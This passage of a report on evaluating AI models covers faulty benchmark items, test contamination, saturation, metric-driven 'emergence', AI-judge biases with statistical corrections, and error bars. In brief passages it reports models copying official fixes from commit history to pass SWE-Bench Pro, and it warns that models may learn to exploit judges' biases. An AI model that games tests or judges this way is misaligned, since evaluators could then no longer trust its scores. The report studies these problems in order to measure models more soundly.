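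A model can pass a broken task with an incomplete fix. Suppose the task is to let people register on a website without an email address, but the test still supplies one. A model that leaves the email requirement in place can pass. The engineers judged that tests that check too little were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. That is less than their minimum of 14.4 points, so models must also have passed some tasks whose main fault should have made them harder.

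Some of those passes may be good guesses, since a function's expected name often follows the pattern of the names around it, and others may come from memory. Models can also copy the answer. The Decoder reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models had found the official fix in the project's commit history, the log of past changes stored with the code. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it deletes the history after the date of the issue and blocks network access.

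### Why hard tests collect bad questions

Both audits cover tasks taken from existing projects. Writing new questions avoids that problem but can introduce another. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert questions, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) first tried each proposed question on leading models and discarded exact-answer questions that the models got right.

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer in the key, and the models can answer 80% of the other 950. A filter that removes the questions models answer correctly would drop 760 sound questions and keep 190. It would also keep nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model would have to make the same mistake as the key to match it. The share of questions with wrong answers would rise from 5% to about 21%, and only careful checking afterwards could reduce it. HLE's reviewers were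 told they didn't need to check an answer in full if that would take more than five minutes.

Later reviews found many errors. The research organization FutureHouse judged about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports incorrect or physically impossible answers to 16 of 99 multi-step reasoning questions. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. For example, the answer to a question about how long a material survives repeated stress depends on assuming a maximum of ten million cycles, but one million is equally standard.

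*HLE-Verified* (2026) covers the whole exam. Its reviewers revised 1,143 questions and could not settle another 689. Models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions that had contained errors, so a good part of their apparent ignorance was due to faulty questions.

HLE-Diamond is a newer, refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists it among the company's current tests and classes the full exam as a legacy one. An AI judge decides whether each answer matches the key. Refining the questions should reduce the errors, but it can't undo any earlier exposure of the originals.

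### Finding faults at scale

Expert review of test items is slow and misses many faults. The 2024 filtering of SWE-bench took about 5,100 individual reviews and still let through at least 82 flawed tasks.

AI agents make it easier to recheck test items. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly secret math problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, then conducted a human review. By June it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

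The third method uses the response matrix and doesn't require anyone to read the questions at first. Truong and colleagues start from the common practice of summarizing a model by its average score. If that average really captures everything the items say about a model's ability, the items must all measure one underlying ability, and a more able model must have a better chance on every item. (This follows from a simple item response model.) For any two items *j* and *k*,

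Cov(Xⱼ, Xₖ) = Cov(pⱼ(θ), pₖ(θ)) ≥ 0

Here X is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, θ is the model's ability, and p(θ) is the chance of success at that ability. The chance of success on each item rises with θ, so success on one item should not be correlated with failure on another. An item that weak models pass and strong models fail breaks this rule, and a wrong answer key is one likely reason.

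The researchers rank questions by how badly they break the rule, and experts read the worst 50. Across nine benchmarks, the experts confirmed faults in up to 42 of the 50 flagged questions (84%). In one GSM8K question, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although the prices in the question included cents. In a Thai exam, scanning software had misread the numeral seven as a three, which removed the correct option.

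This method cannot assess an item that every model passes or every model fails, because there is no pattern to analyze. It can also flag a sound item if the benchmark measures more than one ability. In the four-question truthfulness test at the start of this report, only Model B got the knuckle-cracking question right, and B had one of the lower scores. The method would tend to flag that question, although nothing is wrong with it. The 84% figure measures how many flags were right, not how many faults the method missed.

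The method also needs many different models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organizations, which is hard to arrange for a new or expensive benchmark. They also had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 GSM8K questions, and 98% of the questions it called invalid were invalid. But of the roughly 30 invalid questions in that batch, about 28 had grading problems like the popsicle question, and only one had a wrong answer key. GSM8K is also easy for leading models, and an AI reviewer is probably less dependable on questions it can't answer.

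### How leaked answers change a score

People outside a company usually can't tell how often a test appeared in a model's training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, therefore trained their own small models on ordinary web text to which they had added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test. MATH has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, and a model taking it has to write out a whole solution. Earlier experiments had mostly used multiple-choice tests.

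Including up to ten copies of the test problems in the training text made little difference to the scores. At around 100 copies, which made up about 2% of the largest model's training text, scores jumped to near the maximum. When the researchers then changed only the wording or only the numbers in the problems, scores fell to practically zero, so the models had memorized the solutions without learning the mathematics.

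Even one copy left a trace. The researchers measured how surprising each model found the reference solutions, a quantity called loss, and fitted the curve

L = E + C₀ · C^(−α)

where C is the computing power used in training, C₀ and α describe how fast the loss falls as C grows, and E is the loss that would remain however large C became. Nearly all the models trained on a single copy had a lower loss than the estimated E for clean data. If the curve holds, no amount of extra computing on clean text would match the effect of that copy. This result concerns loss, however, and one copy did not noticeably raise the share of problems solved.

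Models recalled memorized solutions less reliably when they chose words more randomly. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and raising it from 0 to 1 cut scores by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated models and by about 2 in those trained on ten copies or fewer. Scores fell most on long solutions, because one wrong word can lead the model away from the text it memorized. Further training on fresh text also weakened the effect of the leak.

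The largest of these models had 344 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards. The models could solve almost none of the problems without leaked answers, so the experiment can't show how memory combines with real ability in a strong model. The threshold of 100 copies may not apply to strong models either. The rewording test probably does, at least as a warning sign, since a model that understands a problem should still solve it when the wording changes.

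The project also revealed a bug in a widely used grading program, which had scored the official MATH solutions at only about 70%. Schaeffer and colleagues helped fix it and warn that some MATH scores from before August 23, 2025 may be wrong.

### When top scores bunch together

A benchmark becomes saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks with an index:

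S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

The numerator is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of that gap, a measure of how much it could vary by chance. S is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to SE. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, meaning an S of 0.7 or more.

That count depends heavily on how the researchers calculated SE. To keep huge benchmarks from dominating, they treated a test with *n* items as if it had only √*n*. Take a 500-item test on which the best model scores 81% and the fifth-best 78%. Treated as 22 items, it has a standard error of about 12 points and an index of 0.94, which is classed as very high. With all 500 items, the standard error is 2.6 points and the index is 0.25, which is classed as low. Using the full number of items left the order of the benchmarks much the same, but only 18.3% of them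 stayed in the same category. The ranking of the benchmarks is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

The share of benchmarks that were saturated rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of items grows.

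Saturation is good news if the models have mastered the task, but it can also come from faulty items, as the slowdown on SWE-bench Verified partly did, or from a scoring rule that is too easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of an easy scoring rule, from Google DeepMind's benchmark of simple questions. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly in a single try, but the same five scored between 80.5% and 92.4% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and closely related questions.

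### What it costs to keep answers from leaking

The simplest protection is to keep the items private, but then, as with DualChem, outsiders can't easily find mistakes. Only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 current problems are public, so the public could have found almost none of the faults that Epoch AI corrected in June. Some developers can also have access to items that others don't. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it.

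Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that private benchmarks last longer, and they advise against relying on secrecy alone. But their sample included only four private benchmarks, too few to rule out a benefit. Private tests have become common, and they account for 60% of the weight in Artificial Analysis's general index. A buyer who relies on that index can't inspect the questions behind most of the score.

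Dated items, which are questions whose answers appeared only after the model's training data ends, are easier to check. One of Epoch AI's tests consists of mathematical problems from the Erdős collection that were unsolved when it released the test. Seventeen have since been solved, all after June 2026, the latest published knowledge cutoff among the models tested. Anyone can read the problems and check the published proofs by computer. The evaluator still has to trust the developer's cutoff date and needs a steady supply of new problems. Scores from different periods are also more difficult to compare, because a later batch may be harder.

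A canary string is a unique piece of text that benchmark makers put in their files so that developers can find those files and remove them from training data. Anyone can still inspect the test items, but the method works only if developers filter for the string and copies of the questions keep it. It would not have protected SWE-bench, because the fixes are also in the original software projects, which contain no such string.

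Kelly and colleagues compromised by publishing about 20% of their prompts, drawn from across the test. Outsiders can check that sample for errors and estimate the error rate in the rest. A model that scores much higher on the public prompts than on the hidden ones was probably trained on the public ones.

The SWE-Bench Pro tasks are public, but Ganhotra points out that OpenAI hasn't published which ones it judged broken, so other researchers can't recalculate the 80.3% on the sound tasks without repeating the audit.

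## Scoring answers: metrics, automatic checks and AI judges

A sound question with a correct key still needs a rule that turns each answer into a number. Suppose the right answer is a ten-digit number and a model gets nine of the digits right. Exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer equals the key, scores this 0, while scoring by the fraction of correct digits gives 0.9. Exact match suits a bank account number, because a number with one wrong digit is useless for making a payment. A developer who wants to know whether more training is helping would learn more from the fraction.

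A model's score also depends on how repeated tries are counted. A model that solves a problem in 30% of independent tries has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five tries, but only a 0.2% chance of solving it all five times. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in *k* tries pass-at-k. This metric is suitable for a programmer who can test each attempt and discard the failures, but not for a patient who reads a single answer.

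### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Around 2022, researchers reported that large language models had "emergent" abilities, which smaller models lacked and which nobody could have predicted from the smaller models' scores. This worried safety researchers because a dangerous ability might appear without warning. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring rule had created many of these apparent jumps in ability.

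Suppose a correct answer has *L* tokens and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of an exact match is p^L, while the expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). For a ten-token answer:

| Chance of getting each token right | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

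The last column falls steadily, while exact match jumps. A small test makes the jump look even sharper because, on 100 questions, the model in the top row would score zero about nine times in ten.

The researchers checked this explanation on four GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. Exact-match accuracy on the longer answers jumped at the largest sizes. When they instead counted how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. With extra test questions, they found that even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and an all-or-nothing score for multiple choice. They also created an apparent emergent ability in image models by counting a reconstructed image as a success only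 if its error fell below a cutoff.

They did not claim that abilities never emerge, and they acknowledged that errors on successive tokens aren't independent. A jump in exact match can also matter even when the error rate per token falls slowly and smoothly. If users need the whole answer to be right, the model becomes useful to them quite suddenly.

Some jumps in performance remain when the metric is changed. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and tested them on 12 datasets. On four of these, including MMLU and GSM8K, performance stayed at chance until the training loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. For the two multiple-choice exams among the four, they also scored the models by the probability of the correct option and by the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in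 the probabilities. The jump remained, although the Brier score had already improved somewhat before it.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to one of the statistics behind the BIG-Bench result, an "emergence score" that divides the total improvement by the typical step between neighboring model sizes. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get 85/10 = 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent despite the jump from 20% to 90%. The objection doesn't affect the 92% figure, which came from abilities that a researcher had labeled by hand.

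Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer a third explanation. They trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's initial weights and the order of the training examples. At many model sizes, the runs split into two groups according to whether they could add longer numbers than they had trained on. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. Researchers usually train one model per size, so they see a jump when the next run happens to land in the other group. The split remained under a continuous measure of error. It also appeared when the researchers reset part of a small existing language model 80 times and retrained it on data that included MMLU questions, though there the difference was largely whether a run had learned to answer in the required format.

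So the metric explains many of the reported jumps but not all of them, and a smoother metric doesn't guarantee a good forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced part of the difficulty to the wrong options in multiple-choice tests. A larger model might raise the probability of the correct option from 2% to 4% but that of a wrong option from 1% to 5%, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. It would then get the question wrong, even though it gives the correct option a higher probability than the smaller model did. On ARC Challenge, a science test, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. Once the researchers compared the correct answer with the other options, that held for only about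 40%. The Brier score didn't help, because it depends on the wrong options too.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. Scores on one commonsense test improved smoothly in one study but rose and fell in another that differed in details such as the number of answer options. Forecasts seem more reliable when the training recipe stays the same. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which accuracy followed simple power laws in controlled settings, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss tracks capability as long as the training data are fixed. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) proposes formulas for forecasting pass-at-k from quantities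 such as training compute.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) froze its forecasting rule before testing it on ten new training runs, and its predicted intervals for when an ability would appear were right all ten times. This is encouraging, but a method that is right only 75% of the time would also get all ten right in about one such test in eighteen.

### What a program can check

A program can apply exact match to thousands of answers and will always give the same answer the same score. Programs can also check whether two formulas are equal or whether code passes its tests, although the SWE-bench audits showed that such tests often reject good work. For agents, a program may inspect the final state of a database or website, but this can go badly wrong. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline-booking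 tasks. Running a do-nothing agent on a benchmark before its release is an easy way to catch this problem.

Evaluators increasingly use AI judges to assess what simple programs can't, such as whether medical advice is dangerous or a summary is faithful to its source. People can also make these judgments, but they are slower and more expensive.

### How an AI judge reaches a score

The health service that wanted to measure harmful medical advice could use an AI judge instead of its doctors to score the answers. It would start with a rubric, the written criteria for a verdict. The rubric would list the three dangerous errors from the service's definition, any one of which makes an answer harmful. The service would then write a prompt containing the rubric, the patient's question and the chatbot's answer, and ask for a verdict of "harmful" or "not harmful". A program would extract the verdicts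 and calculate the share of harmful answers. Other evaluators show the judge two answers, ask which is better, and calculate a win rate.

Before trusting the judge, the service has doctors label a sample of the same answers. Raw agreement is a poor measure of how well the judge's labels match the doctors'. If 3% of answers are harmful, a judge that never flags anything agrees with the doctors 97% of the time. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa subtract the agreement expected by chance, so that judge scores zero. Of the 55 papers on evaluating agents that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic. Caban chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the proportion may not hold for the field.

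### Biases in the verdicts

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that AI judges gave the same answer different scores on different runs, and that in the worst cases the scores were almost arbitrary. Averaging several runs reduces this inconsistency, but it doesn't correct a systematic preference for something other than quality.

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears. An evaluator can detect it by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders. If the judge picks whichever answer comes first in 20 of 100 pairs, position decided those 20 verdicts. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) ran this test on judges that handle images as well as text, and found that they varied widely in how consistently they preferred the same answer after the swap.

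The same study found that length biased the judges even more than order did, and that some strongly favored wordy answers. Length bias is harder to deal with because a longer answer may actually be better. But according to *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), judges give longer answers higher scores even when the extra text adds nothing of substance. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that when developers use judges to train a model, the model may learn to exploit the judges' biases instead of improving its answers.

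Judges in *MM-JudgeBias* also tended to give their own outputs higher scores. This doesn't prove bias by itself, because a judge that prefers its own answers 60% of the time may be judging perfectly if they are better 60% of the time. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes how researchers separate bias from real differences in quality by using tasks where the right answer can be verified independently. It also cites findings that judges favor models from the same family and models that behave similarly, so stopping a model from grading itself may not be enough. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), telling a judge whose answer it is reading can bias its verdict in either direction, which is a good reason to hide the names.

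Some errors affect a whole class of models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that judges comparing answers in pairs underestimated the mathematical ability of reasoning models from early 2025, which were trained differently from the reference models.

A judge with a consistent bias passes a reliability check. If a judge always picks the first answer and the evaluator always puts Model A first, Model A wins every comparison, and wins them all again when the comparisons are repeated. A second judge with the same bias agrees completely with the first. Truong and Koyejo give position bias as an example of an error that can be reliable and so escape reliability analysis. Randomizing the order would bring Model A's win rate down to about 50% and show that the judge's verdicts carried no information about answer quality. There is no equally simple remedy for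 a bias toward long answers, so evaluators have to compare the verdicts with something outside the judge, usually human labels.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Suppose the judge flags 30% of a new chatbot's answers as harmful. On answers that doctors have also labeled, it flags 90% of the harmful ones, which is its sensitivity, and passes 80% of the harmless ones, which is its specificity. The observed rate combines correct flags with false alarms:

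observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which here is (0.30 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14%. In 1,000 answers, about 143 are harmful and the judge catches 129 of them. It also flags 171 of the 857 harmless answers, so most of its flags are wrong.

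Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges and shows that the raw rate is too high when the true rate is low and too low when the true rate is high. For this judge, the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below 67% and too low when it is above. The distortion is serious for rare harms. Under the health service's first definition, 3% of Model A's answers and 1% of Model B's were harmful. This judge would flag about 22% of Model A's answers and 21% of Model B's, so the threefold difference would almost disappear.

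The correction adds uncertainty because sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. Lee and colleagues' variance formula divides the combined sampling error by (sensitivity + specificity − 1)², which magnifies it when the judge is poor. If doctors had labeled 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers, the 14% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, even if the judge graded an unlimited number of answers. Nearly all of that comes from uncertainty about specificity. With 180 harmless and 20 harmful answers, the margin would be about 8 points, which is why Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot to decide how to divide the labeling. But if the doctors labeled 200 random answers without using a judge, the margin would be about 5 points. A judge this inaccurate isn't worth correcting in this way unless suitable labels already exist.

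A judge's error rates can differ between models, so reusing rates measured on one model can make a comparison wrong. Suppose the judge's specificity is 80% on Model A's answers but only 75% on Model B's, perhaps because B mentions more alarming symptoms. If the judge flags 25.7% of B's answers, the formula with A's specificity gives a harm rate of about 8%. This makes B look worse than A, although B's true rate is a third of A's.

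*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such a reversal in real data. Two judges graded answers by two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to questions from MMLU-Pro. Fiedler measures a judge's quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. In biology, one judge scored 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Using one model's calibration for both produced a confident conclusion in the wrong direction. In math, where the judges' quality differed less between the two models, the estimates were more accurate. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the judge separately on each model before sharing calibration between them.

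### Combining many judge labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels differently. It starts with the rate that people found in a small labeled sample and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on a much larger one:

estimate = human rate in the small sample + λ × (judge's rate in the large sample − judge's rate in the small sample)

Suppose doctors label 200 random answers from the new chatbot and find 16% harmful. The judge flags 33% of those 200 but only 30% of 10,000 others, which suggests that the small sample contained slightly more harmful answers than usual by chance. The original method sets λ = 1, which gives an estimate of 13%. A refinement called PPI++ chooses λ to minimize the variance. For this judge, λ is about 0.4 and the estimate is 14.8%. For a useless judge, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would depend almost entirely on the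 doctors' labels.

This approach doesn't assume that the judge's error rates are the same for every model. In Fiedler's simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, even when the judge was poor. But the gain can be modest. In the example, the margin of error narrows from about 5 points with the doctors' labels alone to about 4. Each new model also needs its own human labels.

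The method fails when the labeled answers don't resemble the rest. Suppose the service made half of the labeled set harmful, to give the doctors enough bad answers to study. The judge would flag 55% of that set and 30% of the chatbot's ordinary answers. With λ = 1 the estimate is 50% + 30% − 55% = 25%, and with λ = 0.4 it is 40%, although the true rate is 14%. The sensitivity and specificity formula still gives 14%, because it doesn't depend on how many harmful answers the labeled set contains.

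Lee and colleagues stress that advantage, while Fiedler stresses the damage when a judge's error rates change from one model to another. Both are right about the case they consider. If evaluators can label a random sample of each model's answers, prediction-powered inference is the safer choice. If they have to reuse an unrepresentative labelled set, they need evidence that the judge's error rates are the same on the new answers.

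### When competent people disagree

Both corrections use the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people agree or that a fixed procedure settles their disagreements. But for properties such as toxicity or helpfulness, one careful person may find two ratings reasonable because the instructions are vague or the context is missing.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study what happens when evaluators force raters who find more than one answer defensible to choose. Suppose 100 people rate a sarcastic comment: 40 consider it toxic, 30 consider it not toxic, and 30 think either rating is defensible. If the undecided people all choose "not toxic", the recorded toxicity rate is 40%. An AI judge that recognises the same ambiguity but chooses "toxic" when either rating is defensible would record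 70%. The evaluator would conclude that the judge misreads toxicity, when the judge and the people differ only in how they settle doubtful cases. The evaluator can't detect this from the recorded 40%, because 40 people who are sure the comment is toxic and 60 who are sure it isn't would produce the same figure.

The alternative is to let raters mark every option they find reasonable, which Guerdan and colleagues call a response set. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. In a preliminary comparison of eight toxicity judges, the one that Guerdan and colleagues rated best by response sets came second to last by forced choice.

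These results depend on an assumption about how often human raters who picked one option would also have accepted the other. The datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers modeled this rate using a range of values taken from the AI judges. The experiments therefore show how much harm forced choice can do, but not how much it usually does. When people and judges resolved doubtful cases in similar ways, the ordinary measures sometimes picked the best judge.

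The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters when to use it. Where forced-choice labels already exist, collecting both kinds of rating for about 100 items recovered most of the benefit in the experiments. Someone still has to decide how to count a "maybe". A moderator who wants to protect readers might remove every comment that could reasonably be called toxic, while one who worries about censorship might remove only those that nearly everyone calls toxic. For the sarcastic comment, 70 people accept "toxic" as a reasonable rating, but only 40 see it as the only reasonable one. A judge could therefore be said to agree with human raters whether it removes the comment or leaves it up, so anyone who publishes an agreement figure needs to state the rule for doubtful cases.

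## How much a score varies by chance

Suppose Model A answers 400 of 500 test questions correctly, a score of 80%. It would probably score slightly differently on another 500 questions of the same kind, and it might also score differently on a second run of the same questions. To judge whether A is better than a model that scored 78%, we need to know how large such differences usually are.

| What could have been different | Why the score moves | What reduces the effect |
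|---|---|---|
| The items | Some sets of questions happen to suit the model | More items |
| The model's output | The model chooses words partly at random, so it can solve a problem once and fail the next time | More runs per item |
| The prompt | New wording or a new order of options changes some answers | Several wordings |
| The scaffold | An agent may fail because it lacks a tool or runs out of steps | Several scaffolds |
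| The judge | Some judges are stricter than others | Several judges |

Changing the prompt can affect a model's score a great deal or hardly at all. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a study in which formatting alone changed accuracy by 76 points. In the paper's own test on MMLU, accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% across four prompts.

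### The standard error

The standard error is the standard deviation a score would have if evaluators repeated the test many times. For *n* independent items, each either right or wrong, and a share *p* of correct answers, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For Model A, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, about 3.5 points, so it runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. If many evaluators repeated the procedure, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many items.

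*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) justifies the formula by treating the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. The formula accounts for variation from the choice of questions and from chance in a single run, but not from the prompt, scaffold or judge, because these were the same for all 500 questions.

### Comparing two models on the same items

Model B gets 390 of the 500 questions right, or 78%. If the two models had answered different questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points, the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. But they answered the same questions, and questions that are hard for A are usually hard for B too. A paired comparison uses the difference on each question, so the shared difficulty cancels.

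Say the models disagree on 50 items, with A right on 30 and B right on 20. The standard error of the difference is then

SE(A − B) = √((0.10 − 0.02²) / 500) = 1.4 points

where 0.10 is the share of items on which they disagree and 0.02 is A's lead. The 95% interval for the lead runs from −0.8 to +4.8 points, so the result is still inconclusive. Fifty tosses of a fair coin would split 30–20 or more unevenly about one time in five.

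A much larger test would help. Miller's sample-size formula gives about 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time, under plausible assumptions about how similar the two models are. If A's true lead over B is 2 points and they disagree on 10% of questions, the formula gives nearly 2,000 questions.

A paired test requires item-level results, which developers often don't publish. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an approximation that doesn't need them. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, the standard error of the difference was usually about the same as that of one model's score. For A and B that would be 1.8 points, which is what a paired test would give if they disagreed on about 80 items instead of 50. Wang tested the approximation only on benchmarks that score correctness, so it may not hold for safety or fairness.

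### Items that come in groups

Many reading tests ask several questions about each passage. A model that misunderstands a passage will tend to get several of its questions wrong, so these questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. For groups of *m* items, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between two items from the same group. If Model A's 500 questions came from 50 passages with ten questions each, and ρ were 0.3, the design effect would be 3.7. The 500 questions would be worth about 135 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow from 3.5 points to 6.7.

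Miller, who works at Anthropic, measured the effect with the company's models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for the groups tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which asks the same 250 math problems in several languages, the standard error nearly doubled. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only 10%.

Miller's correction, called the clustered standard error, uses the test results to estimate how strongly scores within a group are correlated, but it needs many groups to work well. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small math model on GSM-Symbolic, which creates variants of grade-school problems from templates. The standard deviation of the score on 100 problems was 2.7 points when they came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals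 contained the true score just 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, which works much like Miller's correction, raised this only to 85%.

The correction fails completely when all the items come from one source, because 40 SWE-bench tasks from a single software project, for example, can't show how much projects differ. Qiu proposes estimating the correlation from earlier results instead. Using ten public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, Qiu predicted the spread of a typical other submission's scores to within 3%, provided the tasks came from at least two projects.

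Languages can act as groups too. *From tests to effect sizes* (Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos, 2025) tested four models on question answering in several languages. The standard deviation of scores across languages was 5 to 12 points, while resampling the questions and answers within a language typically moved a score by about 1 point. An average over languages therefore depends mostly on which languages the evaluator chose. This matters if the claim is about languages in general, but much less if it is only about the ones tested.

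### Small tests

Suppose a model refuses all 20 harmful requests in a safety test. Its refusal rate is 100%, so the standard formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. This interval is too narrow, because a model that complies with 5% of harmful requests would still refuse all 20 about 36% of the time.

The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. That approximation fails with only 20 results that are all the same. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends either Edwin Wilson's 1927 interval or a simple Bayesian one, which starts by treating every refusal rate as equally likely and updates on the results. Both put the lower limit of the refusal rate at about 84% here, so the model might still comply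 with as many as 16% of such requests.

In their simulations, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 items. Bootstrapping, which redraws samples from the observed results, also fell short of 95%. The Bayesian method had some advantage, because the simulations drew the true accuracies from the same flat distribution it assumes. When the researchers tried other distributions, the Bayesian method generally did no worse than the usual intervals.

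Miller recommends the central limit theorem for tests with many questions, where its intervals barely differ from Wilson's. For Model A, Wilson's interval runs from 76.3% to 83.3%, almost the same as before. Wilson's method is just as easy to calculate and is safer on small tests, so there is little reason not to use it.

### Sharing information between small groups

Tests of agents are often small because a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. Evaluators can get more from the data by combining related tasks in a hierarchical model. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework for this from the UK AI Security Institute. The paper says the framework gives stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, whereas a conventional t-test needs roughly 20 to 30 per group.

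Suppose an agent solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks overall, including all four that involve breaking encryption. Four tasks are too few to estimate its success rate on encryption by themselves, so a hierarchical model combines them with the overall rate. The estimate falls between 60% and 100%, and it is closer to the group's own result when the group is larger or the groups differ more. If the overall rate counts as much as ten extra tasks, six of them solved, the estimate is (4 + 6) / (4 + 10), or 71%. With 40 successes in 40 encryption tasks and the same overall rate, it would be 92%.

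A Bayesian analysis can also estimate the probability that a model has crossed a safety threshold. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a developer that becomes concerned when a model answers more than 25% of test questions correctly, and ask whether 24.9% is really harmless and 25.1% risky. If a model answers 24 out of 100 correctly, its score is below the threshold, but there is about a 44% chance that its true rate is above 25%, assuming every rate was equally likely beforehand.

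This approach requires more assumptions and more checking, because the evaluator has to choose prior distributions, decide which tasks belong together, and confirm that the software found a stable solution. Pulling small groups toward the average can also hide a real exception. If the agent is unusually good at breaking encryption, an estimate of 71% understates the danger, and safety testers are often looking for such exceptions.

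### The same questions or new ones?

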